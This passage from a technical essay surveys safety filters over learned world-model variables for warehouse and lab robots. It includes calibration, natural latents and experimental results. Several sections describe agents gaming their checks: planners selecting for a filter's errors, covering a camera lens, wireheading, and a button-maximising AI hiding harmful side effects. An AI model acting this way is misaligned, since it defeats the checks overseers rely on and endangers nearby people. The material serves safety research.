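3. The current state counts as a failure if the cosine similarity of the projected vectors, which depends on the angle between them, reaches a threshold: $\cos\big(p(z),p(z_c)\big) \ge s$.

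People label pairs of images as matching or not, and the researchers choose the threshold $s$ so that it will catch a given share of matching pairs. With 99 matching pairs and a target of 90%, $s$ is the similarity of the 90th most similar matching pair. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the picture, so the filter learns to look ahead for many possible constraints.

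In a simulated driving task, each constraint was given as a picture of the car at some spot, and the car had to stay out of a circle of radius half a metre around that spot. AnySafe's fallback policy stayed out of the circle from 92.4% of the starting points where escape was possible, compared with 90.8% for a filter built for a single fixed circle. AnySafe's filter classed 48% of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8% with it.

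The labelled pairs also let the researchers express the constraint in metres. When they recalibrated the same filter for circles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, respectively.

AnySafe was then tested on a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table while a person steered it. Each picture showed sweets in a place where they should not go. Across 30 replayed sweeps, the sweets were inside the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden spot that lay between the regions of three fixed filters, none of which flagged it.

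These results show that a picture can specify a constraint well once the system has learned which features to compare. A picture of a packer in orange at one metre shows a distance, a colour, a shelf and a time of day, and nothing in it indicates which of these the robot should avoid. In both experiments, the projector learned similarity from labels based on position, so the researchers had already chosen the relevant feature. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on such labels, and that they tested only pictures like those in the world model's training data. If that data contained only orange vests, a picture of a packer in a blue vest would be a harder test.

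### When no variable matches the concept

All these methods assume that the model represents the concept used in the rule. Fokkema and colleagues, for example, assume that each human concept corresponds to one of the recovered causal variables. But a world model that predicts motion may have no variable for "person". It may represent a packer on foot and a forklift with a driver in its cab as the same kind of moving obstacle.

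The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The things people care about, such as trees, other people and happiness, are latent variables in their own models of the world. People infer them from sense data.
2. People care about the true values of these variables and not only about their own estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than for the friend to look happy.
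3. These variables have their meaning within a particular model, and a more accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. An example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy.
4. So an AI system that uses the person's model may predict badly, while one that uses a better model may leave the person's values undefined.

Observing people's choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a safety officer cares about the true state $z$, but sees only camera footage $x$. The officer picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

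$$v(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(z,a)\mid x,a\big].$$

Since $v$ depends only on the footage and the action, an officer who cared only about the footage could make the same choices. A robot trained on those choices might learn to keep accidents off camera.

The true values of variables matter for safety rules because a collision injures the packer whatever the officer believes. This holds even if, as some critics argue, people don't care about true values. These critics say that people want the truth only because illusions tend to break down later, or that people's behaviour shows little concern for strangers they will never meet.

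Other critics accept the ghost example but think it is unusual. They argue that most concepts survive a better theory with some adjustment, and that people can want tables even if physics has no term for them. An AI system should therefore work out people's concepts, adjust them in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. A related proposal would give the system the person's prior beliefs as well as their values. Evidence that would persuade the person to trust a better model would then have the same effect on the system, so the system would not have to give up accuracy. Defenders of the pointers problem largely agree with these aims, but argue that a system won't work this way unless someone designs it to.

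The most practical objection is that language models already understand ordinary requests. Wentworth replies that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the system, engineers still have to find it and connect the training signal to it. Suppose an AI system learns to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person offers to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The system may represent exactly what the person wants and still produce a design whose harmful side effects stay hidden until after the button press.

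The pointers problem is less serious for the warehouse rule than the general argument suggests, because a model that accurately predicts where packers will be has to represent their positions somehow. The difficult cases concern what counts as a "person", such as the driver in the cab or a hand reaching through a shelf, and engineers can label those. A rule against intimidating staff would be much harder to connect to a learned variable, because a model can predict much of their movement without any variable for fear.

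### When two models must share a variable

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes connecting concepts in a person's model to the internals of an AI system by finding conditions under which two models of the same world must share a variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove the main theorems in *Natural Latents*.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the feeds from two cameras in opposite corners of the warehouse. The engineers and the AI system each have their own model of the feeds, with their own latent variables. The theorems use three conditions:

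- *Agreement:* both models assign the same probabilities to what the two feeds will show.
- *Mediation:* once a latent variable $\Lambda$ is known, the feeds carry no further information about each other.
- *Redundancy:* each feed on its own is enough to determine a latent variable $\Lambda'$.

The central result is that a redundant variable is a function of any variable that mediates. This proof covers the case where the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Mediation means that the two feeds are independent once we fix $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. So $\Lambda'$ can take only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

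A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about the details of a distant portion.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If the engineers' variable mediates and is guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediating variable the AI system uses, then it must be redundant, meaning it is a function of each feed separately. Each feed trivially accounts for everything it shares with the other, so the system could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its mediating variable.

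This helps with the distance rule. If both cameras show where a packer stands, her position is redundant, so an AI system whose latent variables fully explain the connection between the feeds must contain it. But the theorem doesn't require any single variable to represent her position, which may be a function of all of them together. The pair $d+h$ and $d-h$ meets the condition as well as $d$ and $h$ do, so the engineers still have to find distance within the model.

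The result also holds approximately. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about the engineers' variable, in bits, that remains after seeing one feed, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far the feeds are from independence given $\Lambda$. Then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about the engineers' variable that remains once the AI system's variable is known. Suppose someone is within 1.5 metres of the robot 10% of the time, and each camera gets this wrong 1% of the time. The initial uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and each camera leaves at most 0.08. Even with perfect mediation, the theorem guarantees only that the AI system's variables leave no more than 0.16 bits, about a third of the original uncertainty.

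Approximation matters because exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post, notes that typical distributions don't have one, and no non-degenerate Gaussian distribution does. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a July 2026 post, one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that whenever a natural latent with some randomness exists, one without randomness also exists. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in that proof, so the question remains open.

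The agreement condition is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post in the same line of work, describes two models of a channel that carries a million bits. In the first, the output almost certainly copies the input, and in the second, it is almost certainly unrelated noise. Each model assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the other possibility. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, yet the natural latent is the entire million-bit message in the first model and empty in the second.

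Some commenters replied that these models describe very different worlds, and that systems trained on similar data are unlikely to disagree in this way. The post also offers a partial repair. With a particular construction of the latent variables, the two models agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. The general bound for this construction gets worse as the number of observed variables grows. Until someone finds a better bound, the theorem offers limited assurance about an AI system that predicts much better than its engineers, because its predictions will differ from theirs.

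Redundancy can also fail when the rule matters most. A packer who steps behind a shelf may appear in only one feed, and then her position is no longer redundant. Rules about what someone intends or has agreed to are even harder, because the cameras may not show either.

### A shared variable can still be the wrong one

A variable may be a poor thing to constrain even if people and a model share it and measure it accurately. Philosophers call deciding which variables to use the problem of *variable choice*. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed it in 2004 using total cholesterol, the example mentioned earlier.

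Simplifying slightly, total cholesterol $T$ is the sum of LDL ($L$), the harmful kind, and HDL ($H$), the kind traditionally considered protective. Suppose the risk of heart disease follows the invented score $2L - H$. Raising $T$ by 10 through $L$ adds 20 to the score, but raising it by 10 through $H$ subtracts 10. (Several drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart attacks in trials, so the real biology is less tidy. The argument requires only that the two components have different effects.)

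Grounding doesn't solve this problem. Laboratories can label $T$ accurately, and two blood samples from the same morning give nearly the same value, so $T$ is close to redundant. A limit on $T$ may work well in a population where people differ mainly in $L$. If a new diet then raises $H$, the limit still refers to the same quantity but no longer serves its purpose, because it flags people whose risk has fallen.

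Not every combined variable has this defect. In the earlier braking example with a stationary obstacle, the margin is the gap minus the robot's stopping distance. At a gap of 4 metres and a speed of 2 m/s, the stopping distance is 1 metre and the margin is 3 metres. Slowing to 1 m/s raises the margin to 3.75 metres, and so does backing away by 0.75 metres. Whether the robot can stop in time depends only on the margin, so it doesn't matter whether the gap or the speed changed.

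James Woodward (2016) judges variables by how well they serve causal reasoning. His criteria include that variables should have definite effects under intervention and that it should be possible to set them independently of one another. A model that includes both the distance to the nearest person and the number of people within 1.5 metres fails the second criterion, because three people can't be within 1.5 metres while the nearest one is 4 metres away.

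Even distance doesn't fully pass the test of definite effects, because braking can stop the robot from closing the gap but can't stop a packer from walking towards it.

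## What a constraint does when its variable is wrong

A rule over a misidentified variable can permit an action that the intended rule forbids. This is a *silent violation* because the system's own readings stay normal. The rule can also block a harmless action, which is a *needless refusal*. Which failure occurs depends on how the learned variable differs from the intended one.

Suppose first that a variable is missing. The latent vector contains the gap to the nearest person and the robot's speed, but nothing about the floor. The robot in the earlier braking example, moving at 2 m/s, stops in 1 metre on a dry floor and 2 metres on a wet one. To end up 1.5 metres from a person, it has to brake at 2.5 metres when the floor is dry and at 3.5 metres when it is wet. Without a variable for the floor, the engineers must choose one braking distance for both. If they choose 2.5 metres, the robot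 gets too close to people on wet floors, and if they choose 3.5 metres, it brakes a metre too early on dry ones.

If the encoder merges two variables, the direction of the error depends on how it mixes them. In the earlier mixtures of distance $d$ and vest hue $h$, $h=1$ for orange and $h=0$ for blue. If engineers calibrate a stopping distance of 1.5 metres on orange vests, the threshold is 2.5 for $d+h$ and 0.5 for $d-h$. Both thresholds are correct for orange vests. With blue vests, a rule that stops the robot when $d+h<2.5$ stops it for anyone within 2.5 metres, which is a metre too cautious. A rule that stops it when $d-h<0.5$ lets it drive to within half a metre of people.

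A constraint makes both errors at once when its variable is only correlated with the right one. After the vest order, for example, the orange-patch rule missed people in blue and still halted for traffic cones.

People notice needless stops much sooner than violations. A robot that stops for no reason holds up work, and somebody complains. A robot that passes too close to a packer leaves a normal entry in its log, so nobody notices unless it hits her or someone happens to measure the gap. Engineers who adjust thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to reduce needless stops while allowing more unnoticed violations.

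### States that share a latent value

Mootz and colleagues make the problem of lost information precise. Let $\Phi$ be the whole chain from the true state $s$ to the latent value, through the camera and the encoder. The *fibre* of a latent value $z$ is the set of states that produce it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(z) = \{\,s : \Phi(s) = z\,\}.$$

A latent filter decides from $z$ and the proposed action $a$ alone, so for a given action it makes the same decision in every state with the same $z$. If driving on is safe in one of those states and unsafe in another, the filter is wrong about at least one of them, whatever rule it uses.

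This one-line proof rules out many repairs. A better classifier can't separate the two states, and neither can a safety value or a monitor of the world model's prediction errors, because each receives the same $z$ as input in both states.

A second encoder can help if the missing information is in the image. A wet floor may show as a sheen that the first encoder discarded. But if two states produce identical images, every encoder gives them the same latent value. For example, the image can be the same whether or not a person is behind a shelf, so the robot needs another sensor or a memory of earlier images to detect her.

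In recorded data, almost every image has a latent value of its own, so no two states lie on exactly the same fibre. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent values and actions into *cells*. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one, where a transition is one recorded action with its outcome. Here is a small example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
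|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both B and C to avoid accepting any unsafe transitions. That blocks 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. If the engineers accept B, the filter refuses only 10% of safe transitions, but it lets through two of the ten unsafe ones.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. For one latent in the paper, it was 97% to 100% with the latent space divided into 50 cells and 84% to 86% with 200. If every cell held a single transition, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same number of cells, but it doesn't predict how often a finished filter will refuse.

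### Three designs in one maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare the three designs described earlier. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. Separate sensors report the ball's position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera image. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The researchers collected 3,000 episodes of random actions and set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

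| | Classifier on a finished world model | Labels added to world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target overall, but the one on the finished world model accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Its good average hid a missing variable, which the researchers confirmed with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the finished world model got none of the pairs right, while the jointly trained filter got 10% right and the one on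 the separate encoder got 86%.

The filters without good information about the block also made the planner much less useful. With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and reduced collisions to about 7%.

Part of the separate encoder's advantage must come from presenting information in a form that a small classifier can use easily. When the researchers gave the same classifier the full true state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% when it used the encoder, even though the encoder can't supply more relevant information than the full state. The study covers only one maze and one world model, and a heavier weight on the labels might have improved the jointly trained design.

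### Failures without prediction errors

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that an encoder can miss a variable without making poor predictions.

One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres to either side. The encoder records the pole's angle and rotation but not the cart's position. Without friction, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so leaving out the cart's position doesn't reduce prediction accuracy. They simulated two runs with the same starting angle but different cart positions and speeds. Every latent value and prediction error was identical in both runs, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

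No rule over the latent values can guarantee safety when a missing variable cannot be inferred from those values, can grow without limit, and causes more danger as it grows. If the variable affects later latent values, a filter with memory may be able to reconstruct it. If the variable or the harm is bounded, a safety margin can cover it.

The researchers calculate that margin. Let $h(s)$ be the true safety of a state, positive when the state is safe. If the filter keeps its latent safety score positive according to the latent model, then under their assumptions

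$$h(s_t) \ge -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\Big).$$

The first term covers prediction error and depends on the largest error $\gamma$ in the predicted motion of the latent vector, the steepness $L$ of the safety score, and the rate $\alpha$ at which the filter lets the score approach zero. The second term, $\bar D$, is the largest *fibre defect*. A fibre's defect is how much less safe its other states can be than a reference state chosen on that fibre. The score must not overstate the safety of the reference states.

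In the warehouse, suppose the reference state for some latent value has a person 2 metres from the robot, but she could be as close as 1.4 metres, so the fibre defect is 0.6 metres. If this is the largest defect and prediction error adds 0.1 metres, the robot has to keep an estimated 2.2 metres from people to be sure of staying at least 1.5 metres away. The engineers must check that the filter can enforce this stricter limit.

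They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, adding a training term to half of them that made the cart's position easy to read from the latent vector. Both groups imitated an expert controller equally well. On a scale where the centre of the track scores 1 and the edge 0, the extra term reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated margins left some usable track for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the term, but for none of the 29 encoders trained without it that passed a basic test. Prediction error did not reflect this improvement and was slightly larger on average for the encoders with the extra term.

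Almost all the encoders kept the cart on the track anyway, so the experiment is about what engineers could certify rather than how often carts crashed. Engineers also need the true states to estimate the defect, which they can get from a simulator but seldom from a working warehouse.

### A robot that could not see heat

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a real robot arm whose camera didn't show the constrained variable at all. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72°C. The ordinary controller left the pan on the hotplate. A latent safety filter of the kind described earlier was supposed to take over and lift it in time.

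One world model learned from colour images and another from colour and infrared images, and each model's filter ran 20 times. The colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. The filter with infrared never failed.

On average, the colour-only filter took over before the wax reached the limit, but its fallback policy then usually left the pan where it was. In one recorded example, its world model wrongly predicted that a safe lift would lead to overheating. A missing variable can therefore lead a filter to choose the wrong action when it intervenes, as well as to misjudge whether to intervene.

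Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before deployment. Let $Y$ be the safety label and $X$ the observation. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y\mid X)$ measures what remains after seeing the observation. The share of the uncertainty that the observation removes is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

They estimate it by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output and using the classifier's prediction loss in place of $H(Y\mid X)$. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information.

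| Wax task | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Classification accuracy | 87% | 97% | 98% |

Most moments are safe, so a classifier can achieve high accuracy by nearly always answering "safe". The colour camera's 87% accuracy is therefore misleading, and the information score shows the problem more clearly.

To fix this, they trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. Engineers could similarly train the warehouse model with data from a laser rangefinder that the working robots don't carry.

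With the extra infrared training, the colour-only filter learned what to do but not when to do it. An infrared brightness of 0.75 in the wax counted as a failure. This filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.21, while the filter that could see infrared intervened at an average of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The colour-only filter therefore acted earlier than necessary and at much less consistent temperatures.

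Its information score was only 0.15, even lower than the 0.22 of the world model that failed. The test can help show whether a camera captures the danger, but it didn't predict which filter would save the wax.

### Turning violations into refusals

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the rule forbade spilling. The colour camera showed a spill clearly after it happened, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

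Kim and colleagues dealt with the overconfidence through *conformal calibration*, which sets a filter's threshold from examples of failure. In the version that Mootz and colleagues used for the maze, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe actions that played no part in training.
2. Record the danger score that the filter gives each one.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, and let $k$ be $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.
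4. Set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest score, and refuse any action that scores at least that much.

The calculation assumes that the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new unsafe action's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest $k$ places. The probability of this is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\delta$. In the maze, with 598 unsafe actions and a target of 2%, the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

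Even a badly trained classifier can meet this bound, but it has to refuse more safe actions. For the rice, Kim and colleagues calibrated with 50 spills and a target of 12%. The colour-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch had to refuse only at 24% or more. With a full bottle, the robot spilled in 14% of new trials under either filter. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed it in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. Calibration prevented many of the silent violations, but because it couldn't supply the missing information, the colour-only filter also refused many harmless pours.

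The guarantee is also an average over unsafe actions, so a filter can meet it and still miss 15% of the cases that involve a particular hazard, as with the block. In the maze, it applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so at a miss rate of 2%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent unsafe proposals gets through. Refusing an action helps only if the fallback is safe, and braking may not be safe with a forklift close behind.

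Exchangeability is the most fragile condition. A change of vests or many other unfamiliar inputs can break it. It can fail even in an unchanged warehouse, because an agent chooses its actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend them to actions a planner deliberately proposes.

### When the records themselves mislead

A hidden variable can also make the training records misleading, even if the sensors perfectly measure everything in the rule. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives a small numerical example that we can adapt to the warehouse. Human drivers can see whether the floor is wet, but the company's records don't include this.

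| | Dry floor (half the time) | Wet floor (half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding turns out safely | 100% | 10% |
| Human drivers choose to speed | 50% | Never |

In the records, speeding is always safe, because people speed only on dry floors. A robot that speeds without knowing whether the floor is dry is safe only $0.5\times100\% + 0.5\times10\% = 55\%$ of the time. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the earlier distinction between observing and intervening.

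Their certificate doesn't require the engineers to learn how the floor works. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the probability of staying safe until the end of the episode if the robot takes action $a$ in the visible state $x$ and then follows a fixed reference policy $\pi$. The robot may take $a$ only if

$$Q(x,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid x)\,Q(x,a').$$

The right-hand side is the average for the reference policy. Some action always passes, because the best action can't be worse than the average. Each permitted action also keeps the expected probability of safety from falling. So if the reference policy has a more than 80% chance of staying safe from the starting state, the guarantee stays at 80% or more throughout the episode.

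The engineers still have to estimate $Q$ from misleading records. One way is to measure a *mediator*, a variable through which the action has its whole effect on what happens next. The motors' torque might work, provided it varies somewhat for the same command and the floor doesn't affect it. The engineers can then estimate how commands affect torque and how torque affects movement, correct for the drivers' habits, and combine the results.

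Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate in a driving simulation where human drivers braked harder on slippery roads, but the records omitted the slipperiness. Their controller met its target of 80% safety over ten steps, while a standard method that relied on the raw records did not. However, they gave their controller an unbiased $Q$, so the simulation didn't test the difficult estimation step.

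The theory assumes that the hidden variable depends only on the current visible state and not on its own past. A puddle that stays in the aisle all afternoon breaks this assumption. The theory also assumes that the engineers can tell from the visible state whether the robot is currently safe, which matters more for the distance rule. The certificate can therefore handle a hidden cause of danger but not a wrong distance estimate.

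### Searching for the filter's mistakes

A planner that keeps searching until something passes the check makes rare errors much more important. Suppose an unsafe plan passes 1% of the time because of an encoder error. If the planner considers 500 independent unsafe plans, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

About five of the 500 will pass. If the planner expects any of them to deliver faster than the best safe plan, it will choose an unsafe one. This is likely when following the rule slows delivery, because the quickest route then often passes close to people. To keep the chance of finding a passing unsafe plan below 1%, the engineers would need an error rate of about one in 50,000.

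Real candidate plans resemble one another, so a random search through 500 of them has fewer than 500 independent chances of finding an error in the model. But planners repeatedly refine the candidates with the best predicted scores, which can lead them to the model's errors. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) similarly describes how optimisation concentrates on action sequences for which the learned error happens to be favourable, even if such errors are rare in the training data.

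*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured the effect on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. On those problems, searching longer increased the model's confidence but made the plan worse. These were task failures, not safety violations, but a safety score computed from the same kind of latent predictions could fail in the same way.

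Several methods reduce the exploitation of model errors in planning. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* checks each plan against its own prediction, without retraining the world model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on the trajectories that planning produces, so that it becomes more accurate where the planner goes. *Back on Track* (2026) keeps the search close to the actions in its data. According to the paper, this reduces exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it.

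Engineers can also keep the filter out of the planner's search. If the planner optimises with one encoder and submits only its final plan to a filter that uses another, it can't select for the second encoder's mistakes in the same way. The separate safety encoder in the maze worked this way, but the planner made a new plan after every refusal, and a long series of refused plans is a slower form of search. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect over many episodes, because a policy that gets more reward when the filter fails will learn to return to those situations.

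### Altering the sensors

An agent can also get around a rule by changing its sensor readings, like the earlier robot that faces a bare wall. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study this problem for rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can cover parts of its camera lens with pictures of diamonds.

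They analyse the problem with a causal graph. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward. When the reward depends on the image, such a chain runs through the camera.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating the agent's objective from an inferred model of the world instead of from its observations. Writing a constraint over inferred state applies the same idea. Suppose the robot considers covering its lens with a cloth and driving past a packer. Under the orange-patch rule, the predicted violation disappears along with the orange pixels. Under a rule over inferred positions, covering the lens doesn't improve the plan, because an accurate world model predicts that the packer stays where she is.

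Hibbard proves that a simple agent that has to match a hidden bit does best by leaving its sensors alone. The agent sees two related bits and can overwrite what it sees. The bits follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. Overwriting the observations brings no direct reward, and it makes the agent lose track of the hidden bit once a disruption occurs. Hibbard notes that the argument rests on examples and isn't a general proof. In a fully predictable environment, the agent would no longer need accurate observations once it had learned the pattern.

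The agent in this example benefits from knowing the truth, but a badly written constraint can reward ignorance. Suppose the robot must stop whenever the probability that someone is near exceeds 20%, and someone is near 10% of the time. With a clear lens, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so the robot stops about 10% of the time. If the lens is covered, the probability stays at 10% and the robot never stops. The engineers can remove this incentive by requiring the robot to stay still unless the probability is below 1%, so that it can't move at all with a covered lens.

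Kim and colleagues found a related failure in a simulation that involved no tampering. A vehicle started on a hotplate, and its colour camera showed burn marks only after it had left the plate. The safety policy trained on those images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated while the camera showed no burn marks. A policy that also had infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

Inferring the state doesn't help if the rule refers to the wrong part of it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward signal is itself part of the world's state, so an agent whose objective refers to the signal still has an incentive to tamper with it. In the same way, "keep the warning light off" is a rule about the state of the warehouse, and a robot can satisfy it by unplugging the light.

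The reply also depends on reading the inferred state correctly. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), accepts that errors in the agent's model cause errors in any objective computed from it. Everitt and colleagues show how easily retraining could cause the state to be misread. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that wasn't updated to match would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

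They conclude that rewards based on inferred state remove the incentive to tamper with observations only if the reward function interprets the agent's internal state accurately and the observations sometimes reveal the truth. Otherwise, the agent can gain by reaching internal states that the reward function misinterprets. For example, a warehouse robot that must keep its distance from people may gain nothing by covering its lens, but training can still steer it towards a dim aisle where the encoder places people half a metre too far away.

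## Measured constraint violations when the environment changes

To test causal variables directly, engineers would write one rule, such as the 1.5-metre rule, in four ways: over the camera image, over an ordinary world model's latent vector, over causal variables recovered by an encoder, and over the true positions in a simulator. They would set all four filters to miss the same share of unsafe actions in the original warehouse. Then they would change the vests to blue, fill the aisles or wet the floor, and count the unsafe actions each filter accepts and the safe ones it refuses.

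Evaluations need to count both the unsafe actions a filter accepts and the safe actions it refuses, because a filter that refuses everything never accepts an unsafe action. Testing a version that uses true positions instead of the encoder's estimates shows how much the filter could improve with better variables. If that version fails on a wet floor, the encoder did not cause the failure.

No published study seems to compare all four versions under any change in the environment, or to count violations of a rule written over causal variables recovered from images. Much of the related evidence measures something else, such as predictions in the tabular studies and task completion for the object-based planners. A few studies cover parts of the comparison.

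### Partial comparisons

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues comes closest, although nothing in the maze changes between training and testing. They applied one rule to the true state and to several learned latents. They also repeated the comparison with stricter and looser limits on missed hazards, which changed the share of safe actions that each filter refused:

| What the filter receives | Limit of 0.2% missed | Limit of 2% | Limit of 20% |
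|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and speed only | 84% | 56% | 8% |
| True state, including the block | 60% | 26% | 5% |
| Ordinary world model's latent | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| Separate safety encoder's latent | 28% | 16% | 4% |

The choice of representation hardly matters if the engineers can tolerate missing one hazard in five, but at one in 500 it largely determines whether the robot can do any work. A comparison under changed conditions would therefore need a strict limit, because a loose one might show no difference.

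In *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from either sensor readings or small images. They conclude that learning safe policies from pixels "remains largely unsolved". The simulator computed the safety cost the same way for both, so the comparison tested the effect of what the agent could see, not of the variables used to define the constraint.

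Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, compared pixels with a latent vector on unfamiliar images. They trained one classifier to judge from an image whether a vehicle was safe, and another to judge this from an ordinary latent vector. They also tried adapting the image classifier during the test, without new labels. For each new image, this method makes several altered copies, such as rotated ones, and adjusts the classifier to give a confident, consistent answer across them.

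The table shows the share of unsafe cases that each classifier called safe, first on familiar images and then on unfamiliar ones.

| Task | Image classifier | Latent classifier | Adapted image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 0.4% → 53% | 2% → 31% | 0.6% → 7% |
| Simulated cart and pole | 0.5% → 22% | 0.6% → 18% | 1.3% → 17% |
| Small physical car | 2.7% → 18% | 3.1% → 12% | 3.2% → 9% |

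The latent classifier missed fewer unsafe cases than the unadapted image classifier in all three tasks, but part of this improvement may come from labeling more cases unsafe overall, including safe ones. If half of the unfamiliar racing images were safe, the published accuracy scores imply that the image classifier wrongly labeled about 28% of the safe ones unsafe, the latent classifier 36% and the adapted classifier 26%. Adaptation therefore looks more useful than the latent vector here, though nobody tested the two together.

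The unfamiliar images were distorted predictions from a world model, so nothing in the vehicle's surroundings had changed, and no vehicle acted on the classifiers' answers. A classifier can also be confident and consistent but wrong, for example if it mistakes every altered copy of a blue vest for part of a shelf.

### A world model that predicts an impossible escape

A latent safety filter learns from its world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong about situations missing from the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. For one of the regions, the training images never show the car inside. When given actions that would drive the car into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A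 filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the region is harmless.

Checking whether the predicted latent vector looks familiar doesn't solve this, because a car in a safe place looks perfectly normal. The mistake is in the step that took it there. The researchers therefore train a group of $K$ small networks (five or ten) to predict the next latent vector from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, and their disagreement is

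$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k}H(\hat f_k),$$

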